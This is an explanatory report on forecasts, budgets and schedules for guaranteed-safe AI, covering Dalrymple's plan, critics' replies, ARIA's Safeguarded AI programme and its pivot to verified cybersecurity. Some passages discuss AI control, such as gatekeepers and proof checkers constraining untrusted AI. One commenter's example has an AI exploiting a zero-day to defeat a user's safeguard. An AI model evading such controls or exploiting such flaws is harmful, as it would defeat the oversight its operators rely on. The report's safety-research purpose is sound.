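# Cost, staffing and timeline estimates for building guaranteed-safe AI

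## What guaranteed-safe AI requires and how its cost is counted

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for making powerful AI systems safe by mathematical proof. Under these proposals, an AI system may act only if a proof, based on a mathematical model of the world around the system, shows that its actions stay within agreed limits. Developers today rely mostly on testing. They try a system on many inputs, fix the failures they find and release it. Testing cannot show that no faults remain, because no set of tests covers every situation the system will meet.

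Proponents, critics and funders have all estimated what guaranteed-safe AI would cost, how many people it would take, and when it would first be useful. Their estimates are hard to compare because some cover the price of software tools and others the labour of a single proof, and a date may refer to a laboratory demonstration or to the protection of a whole society. Comparing them first requires knowing what someone would have to build.

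### The parts, on an electricity grid

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named and defined the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A guaranteed-safe system has a quantitative safety guarantee, such as a proof that it will never break a rule, or an upper limit on the probability that it will. Three components produce the guarantee. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. A gatekeeper then allows an action only if the verifier has accepted it.

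*How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) applies the idea to the electricity grid. David "davidad" Dalrymple designed Safeguarded AI, the programme on this approach at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Grid operators have to match supply to demand from moment to moment, so control room staff watch thousands of readings and keep backup power stations running at part load in case demand jumps or a generator fails. Britain's National Grid spends over £3 billion a year on balancing, and much renewable power is wasted. An AI controller could choose more precisely which batteries to charge and which generators to run. System operators have not yet adopted one common type of AI controller because it lacks safety guarantees, according to a University of Oxford project on coordinating grid equipment.

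The world model for such a controller would have to describe the lines, transformers, generators and batteries, and how voltage and frequency respond when any of them changes. Engineers know that physics well and can write much of it by hand, as they already do for aircraft controllers. Weather and consumer demand are harder to model. For behaviour that nobody can predict exactly, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model specify a set of possibilities and that the proof hold for all of them. For instance, the model might allow a town's demand to lie anywhere between two curves. A wider gap between the curves makes the guarantee more trustworthy, but it also forces the controller to be more cautious, and if the gap is too wide, no useful controller can be proved safe.

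Errors in the model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the controller is safe for n steps, the controller will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a controller that acts every five minutes, or 288 times a day, with an ε of one in 100,000, the guarantee is about 99.7% for one day and about 35% for a year without any correction. Much of the expense of a long-lived guarantee therefore comes from making the model accurate, or from checking and renewing it often.

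The safety specification would turn rules such as "voltage never drops below this level" and "the grid always has this many minutes of backup power" into equations. It can also limit the risk of harm to people. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) gives the example of a ceiling on the probability that a controller injures someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. Mathematicians can write down such a ceiling, but the people who bear the risk should decide how high it is. The consultation, bargaining and regulatory approval needed to reach that decision count toward the cost.

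The remaining requirement is machinery to check the controller. Engineers can verify the controller once, before deployment, for every situation the world model allows, or they can build a verifier fast enough to check decisions as the controller makes them. The second option avoids proofs about a huge number of situations that may never arise, but it adds a running cost. Because a grid cannot switch off when a proof fails, either design also needs a simpler backup controller with stronger guarantees, and a monitor that compares incoming readings with the world model's assumptions.

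### Why checking is cheap and finding is dear

A formal proof is a chain of small steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A computer can check a proof by testing each step. Finding a proof is harder because a person or program must choose the steps, and with ten plausible moves at every point, there are 10²⁰ possible chains of twenty steps. The search is feasible only with good judgement about which moves to try, and until recently only highly trained people had that judgement.

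People write and check formal proofs with software called a proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq). The part that needs trusting is the proof checker, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for one. Nobody then needs to trust, or even understand, the AI system that found the proof. Most plans for guaranteed-safe AI rely on this by having an untrusted AI do the compute-intensive search for a proof and a small trusted program check the result.

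Something similar applies to physical systems. Engineers often show that a system is stable with a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that behaves like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. V is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step that the world model allows. If such a function exists, the system settles down. A proposed V can be tested against those conditions, but finding one requires a search among endlessly many functions. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, proposes in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 revision of its thesis, to train neural networks to serve as such functions where writing one by hand is hopeless, as it may be for a neural network that runs a power grid.

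Checking is cheap only compared with the search, however. Ammann expects AI systems to produce proofs that may be several orders of magnitude larger than any so far, and regards today's checking software, designed for human users, as a bottleneck. A proof checker also cannot verify that the specification expresses what people wanted or that the world model resembles the real grid, so people have to audit both. As proofs become cheaper, this audit will make up a growing share of the remaining cost.

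### Units of effort

Labour is usually measured in person-years, each being the work of one person for one year. Twenty person-years could be five people working for four years or ten working for two, if the work can be divided that way, so an estimate in person-years does not give a completion date. A second measure, the proof-to-code ratio, is the number of lines of proof written for each line of program verified.

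The standard reference point for both is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to a computer's hardware). Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, reports 7,500 verified lines of C code and 200,000 lines of Isabelle proof, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code. That ratio is a poor way to estimate the length of another program's proof. *Productivity for proof engineering* found that effort, in person-weeks, rose linearly with proof length across nine projects connected with seL4. *Proof Measurement and Estimation*, from Trustworthy Systems, summarises a comparison of 15,018 lemmas in which proof length grew with the square of the length of the statement to be proved. Together, these results suggest that a statement twice as long needs roughly four times the work. They come from software proofs written by people, and may not carry over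 to grids or to AI.

Line counts and person-years are poor measures of the work behind a proof that an AI system writes overnight. *Please measure verification burden* proposes counting money or tokens, the fragments of text by which companies price language models. Its "burden ratio" divides the cost of producing a correct proof, including failed attempts, by the cost of having the same kind of AI write and lightly test the program. The post also recommends reporting the spread across tasks, because the burden varies so much that an average is misleading. World models have no equally settled unit. There may be no programming cost to divide by, and the slow part may be consulting experts such as grid engineers.

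### What a cost figure may cover

Even a careful figure can be ambiguous about what work it covers. Trustworthy Systems puts seL4 at about 25 person-years, while *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the field, gives around 20 for the kernel's initial correctness proofs. The two figures are consistent because the larger one includes design, documentation, implementation, new research and new tools. Estimates for guaranteed-safe AI have more room for this ambiguity because they can combine four quite different costs.

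**Shared tools.** Guaranteed-safe AI needs languages for writing world models and specifications, proof checkers, databases that track changes to a model, and interfaces through which a grid engineer can read and correct it. Every later application can reuse these tools, and Dalrymple and colleagues rest part of their economic case on this. They argue that a full round of safety testing has to be paid for again with each new AI system, whereas good specifications and scalable verification methods, once they exist, should make the next system much cheaper to verify. The argument is strongest for a new controller on the same grid and weaker for a hospital, which needs its own world model and specification. Some of the shared cost may also never appear in a guaranteed-safe AI budget, because AI companies and their customers pay for it instead. In late 2025 ARIA abandoned its plan to fund a dedicated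 machine-learning team because it expected many of the necessary abilities to appear in general AI models anyway (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025).

**Modelling and specification for each application** means finding out how a particular system behaves and what its owners and users will accept. This work starts long before anyone proves anything. One team in the programme, from the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains while building models of those chains, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Modellers of a second electricity grid could reuse equations from the first, but they would have to work out the new grid's network map, equipment limits and public tolerance for blackouts afresh.

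The cost of the proof depends on how strong the guarantee must be. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read and check. They consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough. At level 8, engineers know how much of the range of situations a search has left uncovered after a given time. Level 9 gives a firm upper bound on the probability of failure. They concede that guarantees this strong are very burdensome today, even for fairly simple properties of software, and they hope to hand most of the labour to AI systems too limited to be dangerous.

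**Upkeep.** A single construction price leaves out upkeep, which lasts as long as the system is in service. Dalrymple lists keeping network models up to date among the tasks that an energy application might cover, since the grid changes when, for example, a household installs solar panels. When the model changes, the old proof may no longer apply. An operator can also certify a controller for a fixed period only. This makes the proof easier, but the controller must be verified again before the period ends, or else stop or move to a safe mode. The shared tools also need maintenance, documentation and someone in charge of them, and Ammann lists how to provide these after the programme as an open question.

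### What "ready" may mean

Forecast dates have the same difficulty. The least demanding end point is a demonstration in one narrow domain. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis set the programme a goal of this kind: to show that an AI tool or controller could beat existing operations on performance and robustness, in a field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. For the machine-learning part of that goal, the controller could run in simulation. A successful simulation would show that the mathematics works at a useful scale, but a grid company, for example, would still have to connect the controller to real equipment, satisfy its regulator and keep the model up to date.

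A production deployment includes those tasks. The thesis made production deployment a separate goal, in which an organisation maintains a working system, because many people doubted that anyone would choose a certified system over ordinary AI. Simpler products could reach production well before a grid controller. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that provably admit only people with the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably work only in a permitted area.

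The most distant end point is protecting society against dangerous AI. One certified grid does little against a hostile AI system that can attack the water supply or the telephone network, so the date depends on how many critical systems operators harden and on whether other developers accept similar limits. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than the programme's founders hoped. The programme has shifted to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and expects its most important applications to come from other people after it ends. ARIA still names grid balancing as a possible demonstration, although it has dropped the funding round planned for such physical systems.

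Most published figures address only part of this. Dalrymple attached estimates to the Open Agency Architecture, his 2022 plan for guaranteed-safe AI, and critics have replied with their own forecasts. ARIA has published budgets and deadlines for Safeguarded AI, and its first thesis contains a theoretical model of how many years the world could devote to research. The firmest numbers come from projects with other goals. Teams that verified kernels and compilers by hand counted their person-years, and since 2025 companies and researchers have used AI systems for the same kind of work and can report the days and dollars it took.

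## Forecasts by proponents and critics

The best-known cost estimate for guaranteed-safe AI is a comparison with a particle accelerator. Dalrymple, writing as davidad, published his first plan in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He described the work that AI systems and people would each do, but gave no budget, team size or calendar date. For timing, he required that proofs about an AI system's behaviour become practical soon enough for a large enough coalition to gain by switching to the plan.

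In April 2023, Kolly and Segerie explained Dalrymple's plan in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which they wrote after discussions with him and which he proofread. He agreed with them that the world model would be one of humanity's most significant science projects, but believed it would "still be less costly than the Large Hadron Collider".

### What the collider cost

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, runs the Large Hadron Collider, an accelerator near Geneva. CERN's *How much does the LHC cost?* puts construction at 6.51 billion Swiss francs, a third of it for staff. Of that total, 4.98 billion is for the machine and its sites, including research, injectors and testing, 1.36 billion is for CERN's share of the detectors, and 0.17 billion is for its share of the computing.

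The total leaves out most of the detectors' materials, because outside collaborations paid for them. CERN's share of the materials budget ranges from 14% to 20% across the four main detectors, according to a 2009 CERN guide repeated in Cid Vidal's *LHC Cost*. The total also leaves out operation, which cost about 1.1 billion francs a year from 2009 to 2012. At that rate, six years of operation cost as much as construction. CERN's *Cost comparisons* (2010) gives a smaller figure of 4.6 billion francs, or about $4 billion. At the same exchange rate, the fuller construction cost is about $5.7 billion.

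Dalrymple's comparison therefore implies an upper limit of roughly $4 billion to $6 billion for the world model, more than fifty times ARIA's budget for Safeguarded AI. It doesn't imply a minimum, since a world model costing $50 million would also be cheaper than the collider. Kolly and Segerie do not say whether he meant construction alone or operation as well, which matters because people must keep the model up to date.

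The comparison also covers only the world model. The plan would still need people to agree on a safety specification, and AI systems to find policies and prove that they meet it. Kolly and Segerie expected the whole process to be so expensive and slow that the major AI laboratories would have to stop building larger models for at least a year, and longer if the simulation needed a lot of computing. They did not estimate how much that year would cost.

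Proponents base their case that people could build the model on past achievements such as Google Maps and Microsoft Flight Simulator. AI systems would draft the model from some two million scientific papers, covering every scale from quantum chemistry upwards, and people would check it line by line. The flight simulator is weak evidence because a game has to look right to its players, whereas a safety model has to allow for every behaviour that could cause harm, including those players wouldn't notice.

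The labour needed to check a world model depends on the model's length, which neither Dalrymple nor Kolly and Segerie estimated. Dalrymple pointed to Google's code as evidence that people can review formal text on a huge scale. It runs to several billion lines, and at least three people have reviewed each one. If a reviewer reads 200 lines an hour for 1,500 hours a year, three readings of a billion-line model would take 10,000 person-years, while three readings of a million-line model would take ten. Dalrymple hoped the model would be closer to the smaller size, because he thought the best formal descriptions might be surprisingly compact.

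Reviewers with the right training were also scarce. The plan relied on infra-Bayesianism, a theory for making decisions under unknown probabilities by preparing for the worst case within a set of models. Vanessa Kosoy, one of the theory's developers, claimed that only three people in the world fully understood it, according to Kolly and Segerie, who called this a significant obstacle to a large international project.

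### Whether every computer needs a proof

One commenter on the post challenged the collider comparison with the modest example of a user who wants a screen that reliably shows which program is running on a computer. An AI system could defeat this by exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw that defenders do not yet know about. To rule that out, the world model would seem to need either a list of every such flaw or a proof that the computer's hardware and software have none. The commenter asked whether verified computers cost about as much as ordinary ones. If not, replacing or verifying every machine the AI might touch could by itself cost more than the collider.

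This was a serious objection in 2023. At the seL4 project's rate, verifying a million lines of code would take more than 3,000 person-years, and an ordinary computer has far more code than that.

The replies were only partial answers. One respondent pointed out that verification tools often prove properties of a simplified model that includes all of a program's real behaviour and some impossible behaviour. Using such a model can produce false alarms, but it is much easier to analyse. The respondent also suggested that the gatekeeper need not prove that the computer has no flaws. It could reject any action that might exploit one, and training would then steer the AI system towards simple actions that are easy to verify. The guarantee would be a limit on the probability of harm within the model, since certainty was unattainable anyway.

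The critic accepted that it is easier to prove limits on single actions than to prove that a whole machine has no flaws, but still doubted that such a system could compete with an ordinary one. The respondent conceded that it was "wide open" how much useful work an AI could do under such a gatekeeper. The suggestion weakens the argument that every computer needs a proof. It would reduce the verification needed but make the AI less useful, because a cautious gatekeeper would block much of what people want an AI to do on ordinary computers. Nobody in the exchange estimated how much usefulness would be lost.

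In a later review of the post, another commenter agreed with the objection and found it "very implausible" that a good enough simulation would be as easy to build as the collider. The reviewer doubted that the computing would be affordable, that anyone could prove the relevant properties, and that governments and companies would accept the extra cost even if the technical work succeeded. As a test case, the reviewer chose a robot factory, which seemed about the least that a useful AI should be able to build and run. They did not expect anyone to prove it safe by this method.

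The same review records a disagreement with Dalrymple over whether AI systems created before mid-2024 could run a Tesla factory without people for a year, at more than a tenth of normal productivity. The reviewer was very sceptical and recalled that Dalrymple was substantially more optimistic. The dispute over cost may therefore come partly from different views of AI in general, and less from different views of what proofs cost.

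### The roadmap to 2029

Dalrymple wrote much of the annex to the 2023 post, which includes a four-stage roadmap. The roadmap's dates assume that events move as fast as possible. About two years into the plan, one of the post's two authors reviewed its progress.

| Stage | Date | Goal | Status in the author's later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Early research | Third quarter of 2023 | Academic work and proof-of-concept experiments | Mostly not done |
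| 2. First industry projects | Fourth quarter of 2023 | Projects inside AI laboratories | No longer meaningful, because of ARIA |
| 3. Laboratory commitments | Late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028 | A collective agreement by laboratories to invest more in the plan | Almost reached |
| 4. International consortium | By 2029, with talks from 2024 | A body to build the system | No verdict, but coordination looked harder than before |

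The roadmap's final date, 2029, is the deadline for forming the consortium, and the roadmap gives no date for finishing the system. Dalrymple's stated reason for the deadline was that the plan should not feel like a slowdown to people who want AI to advance quickly. The date did not come from an estimate of the work.

The review judged the plan on track politically but behind technically. The most important of four early research projects was a common mathematical language for world models, which a team of mathematicians at ARIA was still developing. General progress in AI had more or less achieved a second project's goal, language models that can write formal models of systems governed by chance. Nobody had done the other two, which were to train an AI to guide the search for proofs and to build a toy version of the video game Super Mario that demonstrates infra-Bayesian planning.

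The reviewer worried most about the lack of any prototype, arguing that someone should already have built the game if it was easy, and that it was important to know if it was hard. Another commenter, who had studied infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy for half a year, could not work out what such a game would be, and neither could Kosoy. According to a later comment, ARIA then issued a funding call that included a gatekeeper demonstration in a video game.

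The verdict on stage 3 looks generous. It is based on ARIA's funding and a position paper with prominent co-authors, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The roadmap listed such a paper among the stage's requirements, but the stage's goal was a formal arrangement among AI laboratories, and a government grant cannot replace their commitment. The reviewing author still regarded the plan as the only one that could end the period of greatest danger from AI, but thought it would probably not happen in time.

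A separate attempt at a prototype also began in 2023. In May, Turan, Collins and colleagues, including Dalrymple and Segerie, published a roadmap for a small, open-source version of the architecture, led by the AI Objectives Institute. The prototype would help institutions with decisions such as dividing a budget among competing proposals. The roadmap split the work into nine projects, from translating a decision into formal constraints to bargaining among the people affected, but assigned no money, staff or dates to any of them. According to the later review, people at the institute had tried something, but no public result was known.

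### Proposals without a budget

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed that powerful computers should run only programs that carry a proof of their own safety. They wanted this protection first for nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then for AI chips, the factories that make them and their supply chains. They gave no budget, team size or date for any of this, but said that AI would "soon" be able to produce the necessary proofs.

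In their paper, Tegmark and Omohundro note that the world economy produces about $105 trillion a year and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. These figures concern what people should be willing to pay, and are not estimates of what the system would cost. The paper comes closest to a forecast when it responds to the objection that automated programming and proof would take decades. It replies that a few years earlier, most AI researchers had expected to wait decades for what GPT-4 could already do. That is a fair warning against confident pessimism, but unexpectedly fast progress in language models doesn't show when similar progress will happen in verification.

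In *Provably Safe AI* (2024), Goldhaber and Omohundro listed fourteen kinds of useful project, including libraries of reusable safety specifications, a formal model of mechanical engineering, and small demonstration networks with proofs for both hardware and software. They did not estimate a cost or team size for any of them. They wrote that many researchers in the field thought AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD in about two years. They forecast that an AI tool could then build a control system from a statement of the requirements in an afternoon, where a software team in 2024 might take a year.

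AI theorem proving has since kept up with that forecast. The estimate of an afternoon is more doubtful because it excludes the time needed to write the requirements, and several of the projects on the list exist to make writing them possible. Goldhaber and Omohundro concluded that people should prepare specifications and models for future AI while they wait, rather than put large efforts into building systems with the tools of 2024.

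One commenter on the list gave a much longer estimate, saying that even with powerful AI assistance, replacing the world's insecure infrastructure would need at least a "5-10-year Manhattan project". Omohundro answered that if AI advanced as fast as some people predicted, AI systems would do most of the work. The commenter agreed but said automation was not the main constraint, since programmers would still have to adopt verification and somebody would have to replace physical equipment. Omohundro thought programmers would only need to ask AI for verified code, but suspected they would not do so on a large scale until AI had caused disasters. By the end of the exchange, they disagreed much more about how quickly institutions would change than about how long proofs would take.

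Omohundro also argued, in a discussion with another critic, that AI-driven attacks were coming whether people wanted them or not, and that society needed rules proven robust against specified classes of attack. The critic asked whether any expert in formal methods thought it feasible to define those classes soon. Researchers in cryptography, the critic's former field, had needed decades to define concepts that seemed much simpler. The comparison concerns writing specifications, which AI had not obviously made faster by 2024.

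### A charge of vaporware and a bet on a lock

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, called the approach "vaporware" in early 2025, meaning a product that a company announces but does not deliver. He complained that when advocates argued the approach was feasible, they talked about well-understood, closed domains, but when they argued it was important, they said that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. He wanted a demonstration and did not find detailed papers or posts compelling.

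A defender replied that the charge was unfair because less than a year had passed since *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* appeared, and ARIA and others were funding projects to test the idea. The defender added that no researcher they knew of had promised a significant project for 2024, and that several had deliberately chosen conceptual work while they waited for better AI tools. This partly answers the complaint about lateness, although Dalrymple's roadmap had scheduled proof-of-concept experiments for 2023. It does not address Hatfield-Dodds's technical claim that nobody will be able to specify and verify safety properties worth having.

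Hatfield-Dodds had already offered, in August 2024, to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to ten to one, against projects on Goldhaber and Omohundro's list. He singled out Project 3, which would give proven limits on the behaviour of common machine-learning methods, and Project 8, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. He thought variations in how AI chips do arithmetic would defeat Project 3. Omohundro declined, explaining that he was saying the projects should happen, not predicting that they would.

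Ben Goldhaber accepted the bet on the lock. They agreed these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design for a mechanical lock, if the proof does not show that the lock resists mechanical picking, or if manufacturers have made fewer than three consistent copies.
- If the lock passes that stage, Goldhaber wins at the end of 2027 provided that experts have made credible attempts to pick it and failed. If one of them succeeds, Hatfield-Dodds wins.
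- If it is unclear whether anyone made the lock, or nobody makes a credible attempt to pick a verified one, each side gives half its stake to a charity that both accept.

The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the people trying to pick the lock must be able to study it beforehand. Goldhaber questioned the need for three copies, arguing that a single prototype would be an important experiment. Hatfield-Dodds answered that one lock might break during testing, and Goldhaber accepted the three-copy requirement. The team behind LessWrong, the forum that hosted the discussion, would settle disputes.

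Goldhaber staked $1,000 against $10,000. Leaving the charity outcome aside, he breaks even at those odds if his chance of winning is about 9% (1 in 11), so accepting the bet showed only that he thought the lock's chances were somewhat better than that. He later wrote that his estimate had fallen below 10% because he had expected at least one relevant physical project to start within six months and none had. He did not concede, since he was unsure how much AI progress alone might help. The discussion showed no resolution as of July 2026, and the first deadline is the end of December 2026.

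If Hatfield-Dodds wins, that would be weak evidence that such a lock is impossible, because he also wins if nobody tries to make one. It would be better evidence about staffing, because the lock is small and cheap compared with an electricity grid or a world model, and both men treated it as a key test of the approach. If nobody builds one in more than two years, either too few people were available or those who were had other priorities.

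### An estimate with years and a headcount

The most explicit forecast came from outside the dispute. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, surveyed dozens of ways for countries to check that others were keeping to an AI treaty. One was "Provably Safe AI", which they defined as formally verifying AI agents and their AI overseers, so that the agents provably stay within safety specifications designed with human input. They estimated that it would take 3 to 15 years to design and implement, or until some time between late 2027 and late 2039, counting from their report in November 2024.

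Scher and Thiergart rated the approach's feasibility as "medium", which they define as needing some technical innovation that fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. That is up to 200 person-years, or eight times the effort behind seL4. This figure covers only the innovation. They note that putting many of their mechanisms into practice would take thousands of people, and they assume that governments could find them easily. For both the time estimate and the rating, they also assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call these assumptions very optimistic.

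For comparison, they gave 2 to 5 years for tamper-resistant hardware that enforces rules on AI chips, and "1–100?" years for training AI models to refuse to help break treaties. Their range for provably safe AI is far wider than the first and much narrower than the second. They describe their figures as quick and preliminary, and have low confidence in most of them.

Dalrymple expected the project to be no larger than others governments have funded, while his critics expected the difficulty to lie in ordinary computers, factories and institutions. These forecasts are useful evidence of what informed people expected, but almost none includes a calculation. Without an estimate of the world model's length, the number of proofs or the price of each, nobody can work out how much a cost or date forecast should change when AI makes proofs cheaper.

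## Budgets, staffing and schedules set by funders

Unlike Dalrymple and his critics, who could make forecasts without committing money, ARIA had to choose a budget. It launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 with £59 million to spend over four years, according to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024). Its calls for proposals give funding amounts, team sizes and deadlines for most of the work.

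The money was to pay for a proof of concept. Dalrymple wanted it demonstrated by the end of the programme in at least one narrow domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Work began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027, a date that Ammann kept in the May 2026 thesis.

### How ARIA divided the money

ARIA planned three strands of work. Several teams would build tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. One organisation would train AI systems to use those tools. Other teams would apply the results to systems such as electricity grids, clinical trials and mobile phone networks. ARIA invited bids for each piece of work separately, and five of its calls had these terms:

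| Work | Sum | Planned awards | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools: theory | Up to £3.5 million for the first year | 10 to 16 | First year only |
| Tools: software platform and user interfaces | £14.2 million | 3 to 6 teams | 27 to 30 months |
| Tools: social, legal and economic questions | £3.4 million | 2 to 6 teams | Up to 18 months |
| Machine learning: planning grants | £1 million | Up to 5 teams of one or two full-time staff | 3.5 months |
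| Machine learning: main award | £18 million | 1 non-profit organisation | 2 years |

The theorists' task is to define the languages in which people and AI systems will write world models, specifications and proofs. ARIA expects the definition to be about as long as a dissertation. Innovate UK Business Connect, a network that publicises research funding, advertised 10 to 16 awards for this work, and ARIA went on to fund 22 projects. Split equally, the £3.5 million would have given each project about £160,000, enough for roughly one researcher for a year. The project leaders included two independent researchers and Kosoy, the co-developer of infra-Bayesianism. ARIA later listed at least seven of the 22 projects as closed, including Kosoy's, and at least eleven as still active (*Funded projects*).

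The software platform is a larger job. Its developers have to turn the theorists' definitions into working programs. Innovate UK Business Connect reported that ARIA did not expect any single applicant to have all the necessary skills and expected some teams to recruit after their projects started. ARIA would decide after a year whether each project should continue.

The £3.4 million for social questions went towards research that technical budgets often omit. In its October 2024 tender notice, ARIA asked economists, lawyers and political scientists to study how people can agree on acceptable risks and how to govern the organisations that build these systems. ARIA left evaluating the systems' effects on society to a later funding call, according to Innovate UK Business Connect.

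These five sums add up to £40.1 million, leaving £18.9 million for the applications, later years of theory and anything else ARIA charged to the programme. ARIA planned to select about ten teams for the first phase of applications. It funded nine, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

### The £18 million organisation

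The main machine-learning award was nearly a third of the whole budget. The organisation that won it would have adapted leading AI models to do four jobs, which ARIA set out in April 2025:

- help experts write world models
- draw reliable conclusions from those models
- check whether a proposed action meets the safety specification
- train controllers that perform well within the specification, each with a more cautious backup

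ARIA left it to applicants to propose how many people to hire and how much computing to buy.

Much of the call concerned governance and security. ARIA feared that criminals or hostile states could misuse the resulting AI if it leaked. ARIA therefore required the work to be done by a UK-based non-profit with strong cybersecurity and a board whose sole mission was to serve humanity. Companies and universities could set up such a body but could not do the work themselves. In the full application, ARIA allowed up to 10 pages for the technical questions and 40 for the organisational ones.

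Applicants also needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders, partly to pay for running costs outside the research. ARIA therefore expected the machine-learning work to cost at least £21.6 million, including its own contribution of £18 million.

When ARIA offered the planning grants, it warned that it might fund nobody in the main round if no team gave it enough confidence.

### The change of course

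Dalrymple reached that point before the main round ended. In an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, he said every leading AI model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, also exceeded expectations. As the application deadline approached, he told colleagues he would probably select no one. ARIA's chief technology officer asked whether they could simply stop, and its chief executive agreed.

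Dalrymple wanted to offer the tools to AI companies instead. Tasks such as verifying a firewall could help companies train their next models, because a proof checker gives feedback that is hard to cheat. If companies used these tasks, ARIA would gain better proof-writing AI without paying for the training.

He also widened the purpose of the tools, originally intended for controlling physical systems, to include verifying software and hardware and auditing groups of AI agents. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose signals once travelled on dedicated wires but now travel over the internet.

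ARIA then cancelled its planned second round for physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus. The first nine teams could finish their projects, and a few might receive extensions. ARIA explained that the original plan had relied on the hypothesis that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available, but this hypothesis had proved false. The plan was to keep the most capable AI inside a secure facility and release only narrower, certified products, which protects much less once anyone can buy similar AI.

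Dalrymple then became the programme's technical adviser. Ammann, who had helped run it since before its launch, succeeded him as director. ARIA said the contracts, funding and objectives of the teams already building tools would not change.

In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann gave two reasons for the new direction. AI had advanced faster than the programme's founders expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million from machine learning to tools. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

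The first reason is a good argument against paying a small organisation to teach AI to write proofs, since large companies were already doing so, but a weaker one against funding the award's other work. Dalrymple expected "many" of the necessary abilities to arrive without ARIA's help, but these may not include world modelling or the training of verifiable controllers. ARIA stopped the machine-learning work before it began, so the £18 million estimate remains untested.

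### Money for cybersecurity

On 20 May 2026, ARIA offered £20 million for security software with machine-checked proofs. It planned to fund three to six teams at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and one independent team of attackers at £2 million to £3 million. It expected most of the money to pay for computing and small technical teams, typically two to four people. The first projects were to start on 1 September 2026, and all were to end by late November 2027.

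Each project runs in eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, the attackers spend a week trying to break it, and the team spends the last week studying the results and choosing a new target. ARIA adopted short cycles because it expects the range of systems that AI can help verify to grow quickly. A team that fixed its targets for fifteen months might find them too easy by the end.

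ARIA has since announced eight projects worth £22 million, slightly more than it first offered. Their targets include software to contain AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. A further round opened on 4 September 2026 for teams seeking £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. Innovate UK Business Connect said decisions were due on 30 November and noted that ARIA might make no awards. ARIA promises more rounds on its funding page but has not set dates. Unless ARIA extends the November 2027 deadline, a team that starts after January 2027 will have less than ARIA's original ten-month minimum.

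ARIA still describes the programme as a £59 million one, but the four smaller calls from the first plan, the £18 million moved to tools and the £22 million for cybersecurity add up to £62.1 million, before any payment to the nine application teams. ARIA may have spent less than it offered in some areas, or drawn on other funds.

These projects fit the definition of guaranteed-safe AI only loosely. A proof about a firewall needs only a model of how code runs on hardware, which is a far smaller part of the world than an electricity grid. ARIA chose the field partly for that reason, arguing that attacks made only by sending data to a machine exploit a limited range of behaviour that engineers can, in principle, describe completely. It excluded attacks that trick staff, exploit a badly configured system or tamper with suppliers. The projects should therefore produce useful evidence about the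 cost of proofs, but much less about the cost of modelling a grid or a hospital.

Even in cybersecurity, cheaper proofs don't remove the need for correct specifications and assumptions. Ammann wrote in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), a letter inviting applications, that getting these right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". ARIA pays the attackers partly to find mistakes in them.

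### Which promises survived

ARIA's 2025 calls included a detailed timetable. The theorists were to deliver a full definition of the modelling and proof languages in September 2026, and the software developers were to finish a year later. ARIA was to choose two to four application areas by July 2026, then have products or real pilot deployments in each by the end of 2027. The May 2026 thesis has far fewer dates. Apart from the end of the programme, the main one is 2027, when ARIA may open another call for applications.

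| Original plan | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A common language and platform for world models, specifications and proofs | Kept, with more money and more intended uses |
| An AI controller, proved safe in simulation, that outperforms uncertified ones | ARIA cancelled the award meant to produce it |
| Products or pilots in two to four physical application areas by the end of 2027 | ARIA dropped the funding round, though a call in 2027 could revive some of the work |
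| A certified system in everyday use by an organisation | Kept as an aim, mainly for security software |
| Wide agreement to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers | No longer the main aim |
| Completion by the end of 2027 | Kept |

The proof of concept therefore remains, but in a changed form. Ammann now defines success as credible demonstrations on important systems, together with the tools that make them possible. A verified firewall could meet that standard even if no AI controller runs a grid.

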